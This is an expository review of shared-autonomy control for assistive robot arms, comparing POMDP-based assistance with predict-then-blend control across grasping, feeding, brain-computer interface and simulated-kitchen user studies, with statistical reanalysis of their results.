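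Predict-then-blend control gives no help here at first, because the nearest target is farther away than *D* = 20 cm, the distance beyond which confidence is zero. The robot's weight stays at zero until the user has steered the hand 12.7 cm forward. The table shows what happens as the hand moves straight ahead, with *δ* = 5 cm and a blending weight equal to the confidence.

| Distance moved forward | POMDP-based help, equal belief | POMDP-based help, 0.8 on the right object | Robot's weight under blending |
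|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 4.7 cm/s forward | 4.7 cm/s forward, 0.9 cm/s right | 0 |
| 15 cm | 4.2 cm/s forward | 4.2 cm/s forward, 1.7 cm/s right | 0.10 |
| 25 cm | 2.2 cm/s forward | 2.2 cm/s forward, 2.7 cm/s right | 0.44 |
| 30 cm | none | 3.0 cm/s right | 0.50 |

At 30 cm, the hand is directly between the objects and no motion helps it reach both. When the two objects are estimated to be equally likely, the controller gives no help and the user has to choose. As one object becomes more likely, help towards it grows in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. Javdani and colleagues point out that in this position their method can be seen as a form of blending, with confidence in the goal as the weight.

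The arm moves by itself from the start, which is the most obvious difference for the user. If the user never touches the joystick, the hand moves forward and slows to a stop between the objects. If the user pushes once to the right and lets go, the hand continues to the right object, because the more likely goal always contributes the larger velocity. Under distance-based blending, the arm can also move without input, but only once the hand is close to an object.

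Blending also scales down the user's command, whereas POMDP-based assistance keeps the command at full strength and adds help to it. In the example, a user who pushes forward at 5 cm/s moves the hand at 9.7 cm/s, and one who wants the hand to stay still must push backwards at 4.7 cm/s. The user's command therefore always has an effect, but users often have to deal with motion they did not ask for.

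Near the object, distance-based blending gives the robot its largest share of control, whereas POMDP-based assistance fades under the simple cost function. When the software is certain of the goal, the assistance drops from 5 cm/s at a distance of 5 cm to 2.5 cm/s at 2.5 cm. Javdani says that this lets users adjust the final position of the hand. Compared with blending, POMDP-based assistance therefore leaves the user with less control during the approach but more over the last few centimetres.

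The user might have taken a different route. The help moves the hand straight towards the targets, along every axis at once, while a person might prefer to bring the hand above the table first and then lower it. The robot can also turn the gripper without being asked once one object is clearly the most likely goal. The cost function leaves out obstacles, so if there were a vase at (0, 15), the help would push the hand straight into it and the user would have to steer around it against that push.

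### Users who are assumed to ignore the help

The software estimates the probability of an input using a model of someone steering without assistance. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes people do not adapt their steering to the help. Together with the "robot takes over" assumption, this implies a user who steers as if the robot were doing nothing and is about to leave everything to it. Neither assumption describes someone sharing the steering, though each makes the calculation much easier. Ideally, Javdani would have modelled the user and the robot as partners in a cooperative game, each learning how the other behaves, but this takes too much computation for an arm that moves continuously.

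The assumption can produce wrong beliefs. Suppose the user in the example wants the right object but would like to approach it from the left. The belief is 0.8 for the right object, and the assistance is moving the hand to the right, so the user pushes left to hold it back. If this push is as strong as the earlier one to the right, the software treats it as evidence for the left object and the belief falls back to 0.5, although the user's goal has not changed. A different problem arises with users who let the robot do most of the work, as some participants in the first study did, because they give few inputs for the software to learn from.

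In his thesis, Javdani tested how much dropping the assumption could help. He used a simple computer game instead of a robot arm, and analysed the results of 55 people recruited online. They steered a robot across a grid to a goal that they could see but the software had to infer. The robot had two modes, left-right and up-down, and each switch between them took the player an extra 0.8 seconds. The software could help only by switching modes for them.

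The participants first played 26 rounds without help, from which the software learned how they steered. They then played 27 rounds with each of three methods, in random order. One method gave no help. Another gave help using a model that assumed the user would ignore it. The third started from the same model and updated it after every round to learn how that person responded to help. It also looked a few steps ahead and avoided help that the person was likely to oppose.

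The average cost of a round, which was proportional to the delays, was 35.7 without help, 18.8 with the fixed model and 18.1 with the model that learned. The difference between the two models was significant (p = 0.039) but only about 4%, while the fixed model, despite its unrealistic assumption, had already reduced the average by 47%. In this game at least, the assumption reduced efficiency only a little. The game was also fairly forgiving, because a program that can only switch modes never pushes the robot somewhere the player does not want to go.

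The learning model had a larger effect on how often people and software interfered with each other. Sometimes both switched modes at the same moment, which undid the switch and delayed the player. The ratio measuring these clashes fell from 0.057 with the fixed model to 0.033 with the learning one (p = 0.015). Participants also adapted, since clashes became rarer over the rounds even with the fixed model.

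Participants felt significantly more in control without help than with the learning model, and their ratings of control did not differ significantly between the two kinds of help. They thought both kinds of help made them faster than playing alone, but they did not rate the learning model as significantly faster than the fixed one.

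## The 2015 grasping study: faster and easier, but not preferred

Javdani and colleagues proposed their controller in a 2015 paper that also compared it with predict-then-blend control in a user study. They expected participants to grasp objects faster with POMDP-based assistance, move the joysticks less, and prefer it. Participants were faster and moved the joysticks less, but they tended to prefer blending.

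### Ten people, three objects, two methods

A canteen, a block and a cup stood in random order on a table in front of the robot. Participants steered the robot's hand with two joysticks. The right joystick moved the hand in the horizontal plane and had a button that closed it, and the left joystick moved the hand up and down. Neither joystick could turn the hand, so the robot had to do any rotation. Each attempt began from the same pose.

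Nine men and one woman took part, all with experience in robotics but none with this system. They first steered the arm without help and with no objects on the table. Then they practised grasping each object once with each method, repeating any grasp that failed, and they could ask for more practice. Each person then made one recorded grasp of each of the three objects with each method, for a total of 60. Half the participants did their three blending grasps first, and the other half began with POMDP-based assistance.

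When a grasp failed, the researchers discarded the data and the participant tried again. This happened twice with each method, once because someone closed the hand too early and once because someone knocked the object over. The times therefore cover only successful grasps, but with four failures in 64 attempts, split evenly, discarding them is very unlikely to have favoured either method.

Both methods inferred the goal with the same algorithm, so a difference between them reflects how the robot acted on its belief, not how accurately it inferred the goal. Participants could tell the unexplained methods apart at once because only one helped from the start pose. Someone with a strong opinion about robots that move by themselves could therefore have formed a judgement within seconds. This is hard to avoid, since early help is the main difference between the methods.

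### How large the gains were

Participants finished significantly faster (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and with significantly less joystick input (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021) when using POMDP-based assistance than when using predict-then-blend. The F statistic compares the average difference between the methods with how much that difference varies between participants. The 9 in brackets is the number of participants minus one.

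These two numbers are enough to calculate an effect size called partial eta squared. After setting aside the fact that some people are generally faster than others, it gives the share of the remaining variation that goes with the method:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F}{F+9}$$

The result is about 0.59 for time and 0.46 for joystick input. Small samples inflate this measure, and a standard correction lowers the values to about 0.55 and 0.40, which are still large.

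With two methods, the square root of F is the paired t statistic, 3.60 for time and 2.79 for input. Dividing by the square root of ten, the number of participants, gives the effect size that Brysbaert uses, about 1.1 for time and 0.9 for input. Both are close to 1, the smallest effect that a study of ten people can reliably detect, so the study could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. Based on the same statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the average time saved runs from 0.37 to 1.63 times the measured saving. If the measured saving were 4 seconds, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.5 seconds. For joystick input, the interval is wider, from 0.19 to 1.81 times the measured saving.

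Javdani and his co-authors show the average times only in charts, but their plots of single attempts give some idea of the scale. One participant who preferred POMDP-based assistance took about 14 seconds to grasp an object with blending and 7 with the POMDP-based method. Another, who preferred blending, took about 14 and 8 seconds respectively. The researchers picked these attempts to illustrate how people steered, so they may not be typical.

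They also plotted the time saved in each pair of attempts against the time taken with blending. The saving grew with the blending time, and joystick input followed the same pattern. This does not show that POMDP-based assistance helps most when a grasp is hard, because the blending time is part of both quantities and the pattern would appear anyway. Suppose that a grasp takes either 8 or 16 seconds with either method, purely by chance. The average is 12 seconds, so the POMDP-based method seems to save 4 seconds on average when the blending attempt takes 16 seconds, and to lose 4 when it takes 8. Plotting the saving against the average of the two times would have reduced this problem.

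The POMDP-based method was probably faster because it helped during the first part of the approach, when blending gave the user no help. It could also start turning the hand earlier, which may have saved more time.

### What ten answers say about preference

After using both methods, participants rated in a questionnaire whether they would like to use each one. Blending averaged 4.90 out of 7 (standard deviation 1.58) and POMDP-based assistance averaged 4.10 (1.64), a difference that was not significant. Participants were not very enthusiastic about either method, as 4 is the middle of the scale.

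The direct comparison leaned further towards blending. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the POMDP-based method), the average preference was 2.90, with a standard deviation of 1.76. This was not significant either. The researchers say they used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which normally compares two separate groups. They may have meant the signed-rank test, the usual choice for comparing one group with a fixed value. They give no p-value, but an ordinary t-test on the published figures gives one just under 0.1.

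A confidence interval says more than the test does. The standard error is 1.76 divided by the square root of ten, or about 0.56, and for ten people the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way:

$$2.90 \pm 2.26 \times 0.56 \approx 1.6 \text{ to } 4.2$$

This calculation is rough because it treats the answers as evenly spaced numbers. The interval runs from a strong preference for blending to a negligible preference for POMDP-based assistance, so the study did not establish that people prefer blending. It does count against the researchers' prediction that people would clearly prefer the POMDP-based method, at least among roboticists with little practice on an easy task.

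The study was also too small to establish whether users preferred one method. If the true preference were as strong as the measured one, a study with ten participants would have only about a 40% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 25 participants.

Participants also disagreed, which the average of 2.90 doesn't show. At most four of the ten can have preferred the POMDP-based method, because their answers add up to 29, and five answers of 5 or more would have brought the total to at least 30 even if everyone else had answered 1. Javdani and colleagues mention more than one user who did prefer it.

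Participants agreed more strongly that they felt in control with blending, which was the clearest result in the questionnaire (Z = -2.687, p = 0.007, reported in the 2017 paper). The difference remains significant after correction for all five questions. Individual answers can be partly inferred from the Z value. The test ranks the ten differences by size and adds up the ranks on each side. With answers in whole numbers, the usual formula gives -2.687 only if nine people rated control higher with blending and the tenth rated it the same or slightly lower.

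At least two people preferred the POMDP-based method, so at least one of them preferred it despite feeling less in control. Feeling in control evidently mattered to participants, but it did not determine every participant's preference. In their abstract, Javdani and colleagues call the ratings mixed and say that users cited a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly. That describes the evidence better than saying users simply preferred blending.

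Participants rated the POMDP-based method higher for working quickly, so they recognised that it was faster. A mistaken impression that it was slow therefore cannot explain why they did not prefer it. Ratings of the two methods were also closer on "the robot did what I wanted" than on control. Javdani and his co-authors suggest that for some users the robot moved as they wished even though they did not feel they were steering it.

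Some participants in the 2012 HERB experiment did not notice that the aggressive setting had taken over. In the grasping study, however, the arm moved while the joysticks were still, so participants could not mistake its motion for their own steering.

### Letting the robot work, or steering against it

The participants' comments help explain the lower ratings. One said the POMDP-based method took more practice but made them a little faster once they had learned it, and added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Another complained that it did unexpected things and caused unplanned motion. Participants also said they had to compensate for it when they steered. A third disliked it at first, began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, and thought more experience might strengthen the preference.

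The last comment matters because participants had so little experience. Each person made at least three practice grasps and three recorded ones with each method, and at 7 to 14 seconds per grasp, that is about a minute of steering per method. A minute is enough to get used to blending, which feels like direct teleoperation until the hand comes close to an object, but it may not be enough to learn when an arm that moves on its own needs no input.

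To see how people used the help, Javdani and his co-authors plotted the joystick input over time in each of the three directions, alongside the motion the robot added and the help the controller would have given if it had known the goal. Another chart shows the dot product of the user's input and the robot's help, which is positive when the two point the same way and negative when they oppose each other.

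Some participants who preferred the POMDP-based method changed how they steered to take advantage of it. They let the robot do most of the moving and gave just enough input to guide it to the right object. One gave no joystick input in one of the three directions during any of their three recorded grasps with this method, because the assistance always moved the hand towards all the objects in that direction.

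Those who preferred blending often pushed against the POMDP assistance. In the plotted example, the participant opposed the robot's motion in one direction, and would also have opposed the motion the controller would have chosen had it known the goal. At least in that attempt, the participant resisted because the robot was taking a different route from the one they wanted, not because it was unsure of the goal or heading for the wrong object. Javdani and his co-authors also conclude that their cost function did not describe how this person wanted to do the task. The participant still finished faster than with blending.

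The controller's design also explains why such a struggle can last. The help added to the user's command depends only on the hand's position and the belief about the user's goal, so pushing harder against it reduces it only if the push also changes that belief. If all the objects lie ahead and the user pulls back, the pull is about equally unlikely for every goal, so the belief hardly changes and the robot keeps pushing forward. The cost function's penalty for departing from the user's command limits the size of the help but does not reduce it when the user resists.

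This suggests that the dislike may have had little to do with treating the goal as unknown. The POMDP-based controller also helped earlier than the blending method, added its help to the user's command instead of taking a share of the motion, and moved without user input when far from the objects. Participants could have objected to any of these differences, or to the straight route. The study tested only one setting of each method, so finding out which mattered would require another study that changed one difference at a time.

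### Reasons not to be surprised

Javdani and his co-authors were surprised that participants did not prefer the faster method, even though they knew they were faster with it. They cited earlier work in which satisfaction rose with speed even when people gave up control, and noted that where users had preferred more control, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, completion times had been indistinguishable.

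*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014) found that workers preferred to give control authority to the robot (p < 0.001), but it is a weak comparison for the 2015 grasping study. The authority was over scheduling, and workers were willing to give up their role in it if keeping that role made the team less efficient. Someone who accepts a robot's schedule may still want a robot arm to follow their joystick input.

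Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment fits the 2015 result better than it first appears, because their participants disagreed about strong help on easy tasks even when the robot was correct. Javdani and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper that they chose grasping as a simple task where direct teleoperation is relatively easy. Split preferences on such a task would be expected from the 2012 data, especially if the time saved was only a few seconds per grasp.

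The study did not record any grasps with direct teleoperation, so it cannot show whether either kind of help was better than none, or whether participants would have preferred no help. It also cannot show what people without robotics training would think. Roboticists may work out what a controller is doing unusually quickly, which should make them more comfortable with it. But they may also expect a robot to do exactly what they command, and be more annoyed when it does not.

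Javdani and his co-authors called for more detailed studies of exactly what users disliked, so that the cost function could avoid it, and suggested that the assistance might have to learn each user's way of working. *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, by Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa, cited the grasping study as evidence that people steer differently when they have help. It proposed software that learns how users respond and avoids help they would resist, the same idea as the learning model in Javdani's grid game.

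The grasping study supports this idea only in part. The same people steered differently under two kinds of help, but the study recorded no unassisted steering, so its data cannot be used to measure how much either kind changed their behaviour. Aronson and Short (2024) give firmer support for the general point in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. They report that participants could overcome the assistance and reach their goal, which required correcting for the system's unfamiliar responses.

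Other researchers have sometimes overstated the preference result. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2019), in *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation*, write that users like to keep as much control as possible and prefer arbitration, meaning blending, to hindsight optimization. But the grasping study found only a non-significant preference for blending among ten people, and the journal version, which they cite, also reports a feeding experiment in which users preferred the POMDP-based method. Later in the same paper, they accurately describe user satisfaction as mixed.

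A pilot experiment by Oh and colleagues shows that people can resist predict-then-blend assistance too. Eight people used hand gestures to steer a simulated gripper, with a blending controller that inferred their goal. Without obstacles, they were faster with the controller than with direct control. With obstacles, they were slightly slower, because they steered in curves and the software, trained on attempts without obstacles, often predicted the wrong goal. Oh and colleagues report that participants then had to fight the controller to get the gripper where they wanted it. They were resisting a wrong prediction, whereas the participant in the 2015 plots was resisting a route the robot would have taken even if it had known the goal.

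## Steering by brain-computer interface: what was compared and what was not

Some people who could benefit from a robot arm cannot hold a joystick. A few of them have steered an arm with a brain-computer interface, which records electrical activity in the brain and turns it into commands with a program called a decoder. These commands are much noisier than a joystick's, so the arm wavers and drifts, and sometimes the hand opens when the user is trying to keep it closed.

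The best-known studies of shared autonomy with a brain-computer interface compared predict-then-blend control with unaided control, but not with POMDP-based assistance. Javdani and Bagnell, who proposed the POMDP-based controller with Srinivasa in 2015, also co-authored the first of these studies, *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015). The experiments show how much blending can help people with paralysis, but not whether another kind of assistance would help more.

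### Blending for a noisy signal

Muelling and colleagues used a robot arm with seven joints and a three-fingered hand. Their decoder used the user's brain signals to estimate the hand's velocity in three directions and the speed at which it opened or closed. The user could control all four movements at once without switching modes, but could not turn the hand. A depth camera located the objects on the table, and the software matched them to a library of 3D models, each with a set of suitable grasps.

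The software had to work out which grasp the user wanted, even with only one object on the table. Muelling and colleagues gave each grasp an approach cone, which they call a capture envelope. The cone starts near the object and widens along the direction from which the hand should arrive. The software rules out a grasp if the hand is outside its cone. Of the remaining grasps, it favours those the hand is already close to and roughly aligned with.

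The cone prevents a mistake that a controller using only distance would make. Suppose the only good grasp on a block is from above and the hand is beside the block, 8 cm from the grasp position. The distance-only controller would assign that grasp high confidence and pull the hand sideways into the block. With the cone, the controller gives no help until the user has steered the hand above the block.

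When there are several objects, the software first estimates how likely each is to be the target. It uses the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probabilities that fit the observed steering while assuming as little else as possible. In practice, this is the route-based rule that Dragan and Srinivasa used in 2012, with routes measured by straight-line distance and all objects equally likely at the start. The software then helps only towards the best grasp on the most probable object, so this is predict-then-blend control.

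The blending formula is the same as Dragan and Srinivasa's, except that Muelling and colleagues use *α* for the user's share, the reverse of the usual convention. An *α* of 0.1 in their paper is therefore an arbitration weight of 0.9. The user's share falls along an S-shaped curve as the hand moves down the cone:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-aD+o}}$$

Here *D* is the distance left to the grasp position, scaled so that it is 1 at the wide end of the cone and 0 at the grasp. The constants *a* and *o* set how suddenly control passes to the robot. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, tested the same system with *a* = 11.6, *o* = 6.9 and a cone 25 cm long, which gives these shares:

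| Distance to grasp position | User's share (*α*) | Robot's share (arbitration weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20 cm | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 15 cm | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 cm | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 5 cm | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 cm | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Muelling and colleagues' formula includes a minimum user share that they could adjust to each person's ability. In the 2016 tests, this minimum was 0.001, so the user had almost no influence on the hand's position at the moment of grasping. Even when the robot is 5 cm from the object, a user's command to move at 20 cm/s would move the hand at only 0.2 cm/s. To let the user break away, Muelling and colleagues raise the user's share when the user's command and the robot's differ greatly.

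The system also helped control the fingers. It ignored commands to close the hand until the hand had nearly reached the grasp position, and once the hand held an object, the system kept it squeezing until the user gave a strong signal to let go.

### Two people with tetraplegia

Two people with tetraplegia, or paralysis of all four limbs, tested the system. One was a 54-year-old woman with a degenerative disease who had used an implanted interface for about two and a half years. Her signals had worsened in that time, and she could control only four movements of a robot arm, down from as many as ten. The other was a 28-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, whose electrodes had been in place for about two months. Downey and colleagues thought his control was probably worse because the electrodes were in areas of the brain that mainly process sensation, not in the motor cortex.

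The main test was an adaptation of the Action Research Arm Test, which therapists use to assess arm function after a stroke. The participant had two minutes to pick up an object on the left of the table and put it on a raised surface on the right. Muelling and colleagues used blocks of four sizes, from 2.5 to 10 cm, and also gave the woman a ball. Each participant made three attempts in a row with the same object and control mode, without being told the mode, and then rated the difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

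Downey and colleagues reported more sessions of this test, without the ball. Their data include two of the sessions from the 2015 paper.

| Person and report | Success with help | Success without help | Time with help | Time without help | Difficulty with help | Difficulty without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 2015 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 7 to 72 s | none | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Man, 2015 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 12 to 74 s | none | 3.2 | 7.8 |
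| Woman, 2016 | 28 of 36 | 8 of 36 | median 17.5 s | median 31.5 s | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Man, 2016 | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 | median 35 s | none | 4.4 | 8.1 |

These effects are much larger than those in the 2015 grasping study because here participants could often finish the task only with help. The woman failed every unaided attempt in the 2015 data but succeeded in 22% of her unaided attempts over three sessions, which shows that a single session can be misleading. Her median time was shorter with help, but with only eight unaided successes the difference was not significant (p = 0.31).

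The significance tests compare attempts, not people, so they show that the help worked for these two participants on those days (p < 0.001 for the success rates of each) but not how it would work for other people with implants.

The woman also did an adapted version of Box and Blocks, in which she moved a 7.5 cm block across the table as many times as possible in two minutes. She averaged 5.2 transfers with help and 2.6 without, and rated the difficulty 3.0 with help and 6.6 without. The two sessions differed, however. In the first, she made 7, 2 and 6 transfers with help and 4, 6 and 2 without, results that Muelling and colleagues called inconclusive. During that session, the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view, and she sometimes moved the block before the software found it again.

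For the second session, the researchers put the block in a random place after each transfer, filtered the hand signal in the assisted mode, and asked her to wait until the experimenter's hand was clear. She made 4 and 7 transfers with assistance, and 1 and 0 without it. Her assisted average rose only from 5 to 5.5, while her unaided average fell from 4 to 0.5. The gap therefore widened mostly because her unaided control got worse, which could reflect the new procedure or poorer brain signals that day.

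### Choosing between two objects

Only the man took part in the tests with two objects, because the woman's surgeons had removed her electrodes by the time of the 2016 version. In the 2015 version, he had to grasp whichever of two 7.5 cm blocks the experimenter named. The blocks were 10 to 31 cm apart, and the software was not given his target. He succeeded in 32 of 36 attempts, taking 17.6 seconds on average. Only one of the four failures occurred because the software inferred the wrong goal. He did not try the task unaided because he had already failed to grasp single objects that way.

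Downey and colleagues added the missing comparison between control with and without help. They placed two cubes 10 cm apart and gave the participant a minute to lift the correct one. He made 24 attempts with help and 24 without, in random blocks. He succeeded in 92% of attempts with help and 46% without. His median time was 8.3 seconds with help and 26.3 without, and his average difficulty rating was 1.4 with help and 5.6 without.

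The participant's failures suggest that he lacked the precision to close the hand around the cube without knocking it away, and that he had less trouble choosing a cube. In the 13 unaided failures, he pushed the cube out of the arm's reach 8 times, ran out of time 5 times, and never lifted the wrong cube. With help, he lifted the wrong cube once.

The woman's movements in the single-object test are consistent with this. In successful attempts, the hand travelled a median of 2.04 m before the first grasp without help and 0.70 m with it. The cube was about half a metre from the starting position in a straight line. After the grasp, the distances were similar (1.51 m without help and 1.34 m with it). Help also slowed the hand near the table, which Downey and colleagues considered an advantage because a fast hand tended to knock the object away.

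It is hard to tell which part of the help mattered, because the assisted mode included the camera, the blending, the finger control and the filtered release signal, and the unaided mode had none of them. Ignoring premature commands to close the hand might have prevented some failures by itself.

Neither study asked participants how much in control they felt or which mode they preferred, and difficulty ratings are a poor substitute. Downey and colleagues report that participants noticed when the assistance was active but never complained that it interfered with what they were trying to do. This is weak evidence about preference, though it differs from the complaints in the 2015 grasping study. In one recorded example, the man also steered away from the wrong cube after the software had chosen it.

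### The comparison that is still missing

In the journal version of *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) describe tests with two people at various times after implantation. They again report that the assistance improved performance and made previously impossible tasks possible. Their summary of the results includes no comparison with POMDP-based assistance.

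Later experiments follow the same pattern. In *Shared Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface*, Kokorin, Zehra and colleagues found that shared control of an arm raised the success rate by an average of 36.1% over direct control (95% confidence interval 25.3% to 46.9%). In 2025, engineers at UCLA tested an AI "co-pilot" for an interface that reads brain signals from outside the skull. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, a participant with paralysis performed almost four times as well with the co-pilot, and could move blocks with a robot arm only with its help.

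One reason for this pattern may be that unaided control is the natural baseline when people can barely do the task alone. Another may be the lack of standard evaluation, which the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to comparing methods in this field.

*A POMDP-Based Optimal Control of P300-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Park, Kim and Song) uses a POMDP to optimise the interface itself, not to choose how a robot should help. *STREAMS* (2024), a paper on controlling robots with signals from the body, mentions both blending with a neural decoder and continuous help based on a probability distribution over goals. It faults the second for not handling imprecise input, but only as a remark in its review of earlier work, not as a result.

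### What noise could change

With no direct comparison, one can only infer how the two methods would perform with a noisy signal. The most obvious effect is that the software would take longer to identify the user's goal. Suppose there are two equally likely objects and each joystick input points towards the intended one four times out of five. If the software is given this error rate, it needs about 3 inputs on average to assign 90% probability to the intended object. If a decoded signal points the correct way only three times out of five, it needs about 30.

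The software can also become confident in the wrong object. In this example, if it uses a user model made for joysticks and treats the decoded signal as equally reliable, it reaches 94% confidence in the wrong object before the intended one in about 31% of attempts, compared with 6% for the joystick. The user model of Javdani and colleagues would therefore need adjusting to each person's decoder.

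When the system is slow to infer the user's goal, POMDP-based assistance should have an advantage during the approach. The woman's hand travelled about four times the necessary distance before her first unaided grasp, so assistance had plenty of room to shorten the path. *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence-weighted blending on a mobile robot that people steered with simulated brain commands. The help shortened their routes most clearly when the commands were noisier and more discrete, which gives some support to the idea that help is worth more when the input is worse. Because the experiment used blending, it supports the value of help in general, not of POMDP-based assistance in particular.

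Near the object, the advantage probably reverses. Blending reduces the user's command to 1% at 5 cm from the grasp, which removes almost all the noise and almost all the user's control. The 2015 version of POMDP-based assistance fades there and leaves the user's command at full strength, so the arm would have been unsteady just where these two participants needed the most help. A different cost function could keep the assistance strong until the grasp, but the noise in the user's command would still reach the arm.

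Constant help could also override a weak signal, because someone using a decoder may not be able to push steadily against the help. When Muelling and colleagues had the woman open a door with the arm, she succeeded four times, but in two other attempts she turned the handle and then could not command the arm to move backward and pull the door open. If the help had been pushing the arm towards the wrong place, she might not have been able to stop it.

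Downey and colleagues similarly designed their tests to keep the user's contribution high, citing reports that users became frustrated when a system was obviously acting by itself. In their main test, participants had complete control of the arm 51% of the time on average. POMDP-based assistance would have been active for most of that time.

### Thirty healthy adults in a simulated kitchen

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) reports a larger experiment with brain signals, which compared different amounts of automation. Researchers at Araya, a company in Tokyo, had 30 healthy adults work in pairs to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen, with each person commanding one mobile robot. Participants chose between two options by imagining a left or right movement, which electrodes on the scalp (EEG) detected. An eye tracker recorded where they looked,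 and a sensor on the jaw muscle let them cancel a choice by clenching their teeth.

At the lowest level of automation, participants drove the robot by looking at areas of the screen, selected objects with their eyes, and chose actions with imagined movements. At the middle level, which the paper calls shared autonomy, they looked at a destination and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest level, they only chose a meal and a drink, and the robot did everything else. Even at the middle level, the person gave a command and the robot then carried it out, so this was not shared autonomy in the sense of two parties steering the same motion.

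| | Lowest automation | Middle level | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who completed the task | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Full automation was fastest, and participants rated it significantly easier to use and less work than either alternative. They generally preferred it for routine tasks. Some wanted more feedback and a way to intervene.

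The evidence that full automation left people feeling less in control is weak. Ratings of positive agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their results, differed across the three levels of automation (p = 0.046). But no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the largest difference, between the middle level and full automation, had a p-value of 0.065. Ratings of helplessness did not differ significantly either.

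The higher success rate at the middle level was not significant, and it may have been due more to the input device than to the division of control. The EEG decoder was only 59% accurate in offline tests, against 50% for guessing. Full automation relied on it alone to choose the food and drink, while at the middle level participants first selected the object with the more reliable eye tracker. None of the fully automated attempts ran out of time, so all five failures involved the wrong item. The Araya researchers note that letting people choose with their eyes under full automation might have changed the result.

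*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* seems to contradict earlier work cited in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, in which users preferred more control even though a fully autonomous robot could do better than they could by brain signal alone. However, full automation saved more than four and a half minutes over the middle level in the kitchen experiment, a much larger saving than in most arm studies. The participants also had no physical need to practise doing things for themselves. People who depend on a caregiver every day might value control more, a possibility the Araya researchers raise but did not test.

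## The feeding study: users prefer the POMDP-based help

In the 2015 grasping study, participants were faster with POMDP-based assistance but tended to prefer blending. In their 2017 preprint, Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods on a harder task, steering a fork to a bite of food. These participants preferred the POMDP-based method to blending, although they felt less in control with it.

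Javdani, Admoni and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2018 as *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration*. In the abstract, they claim that their method is faster and needs less user input than methods that first predict a goal, but they make no claim about which method users prefer.

### Steering a fork to a marshmallow

The researchers chose eating because it matters a great deal to people who use assistive arms and few of them attempt it with the arm. The JACO owners whom Herlant and colleagues interviewed often had their caregivers feed them.

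Participants sat in front of a plate with three bites of food and a Kinova Mico arm holding a fork. The arm first moved to where its wrist camera could see the plate. While the software located the bites, the participant said aloud which one they wanted. They then steered the fork directly above that bite and held down the mode button to show that they had finished. The robot lowered the fork straight down, speared the bite and served it, but the measurements cover only the steering.

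The experiment compared direct teleoperation, blending with the distance-based confidence from Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 paper, POMDP-based assistance, and full automation, in which the software chose a bite without the participant steering or naming one beforehand.

The 23 participants (11 men and 12 women, aged 19 to 59) came from the local community. Each made five attempts with each of the four methods. After each method they rated the four statements from the grasping study and a new one, "My goals were perceived accurately". At the end they ranked the methods.

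The analysis covers 22 people, because one participant did not understand the instructions. Another never used blending because one of the robot's fingers broke, so the researchers left that person out of the ranking too. Two more people each missed one attempt. Javdani and his co-authors averaged each person's five attempts before running statistical tests, so every participant counted once, unlike in the brain-computer interface studies, where each attempt counted separately.

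### Results measure by measure

The table gives the p-value wherever the researchers found a significant difference between two methods.

| Measure | POMDP-based against blending | POMDP-based against direct | Blending against direct | Full automation against POMDP-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | higher, 0.0498 | higher, 0.021 | not significant | not significant |
| Completion time | shorter, < 0.001 | shorter, < 0.001 | not significant | shorter, 0.001 |
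| Mode switches | fewer, < 0.001 | fewer, < 0.001 | not significant | not significant |
| Joystick input | less, < 0.001 | less, < 0.001 | less, 0.026 or 0.004 | less, < 0.001 |
| "I felt in control" | lower, < 0.001 | lower, 0.008 | lower, 0.002 | lower, < 0.001 |
| "Able to accomplish the tasks quickly" | higher, 0.010 | higher, 0.043 | not significant | not significant |
| "Would like to use the system" | higher, 0.012 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
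| Ranking | higher, 0.006 | not significant | not significant | not significant |

With POMDP-based assistance, people lined up the fork in 18.5 seconds on average. With blending, the robot took longer than that, 29.4 seconds on average, to start helping, and it helped during only 31% of the time people spent steering. If the help continued until the end once it started, the average blending attempt would have taken about 43 seconds by these figures.

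Blending reduced joystick input compared with direct teleoperation, but success, time and mode switches did not differ significantly. The joystick comparison has two published p-values, 0.026 and 0.004. The difference is significant with either value, but the researchers' chart marks it as below 0.01, which fits only 0.004.

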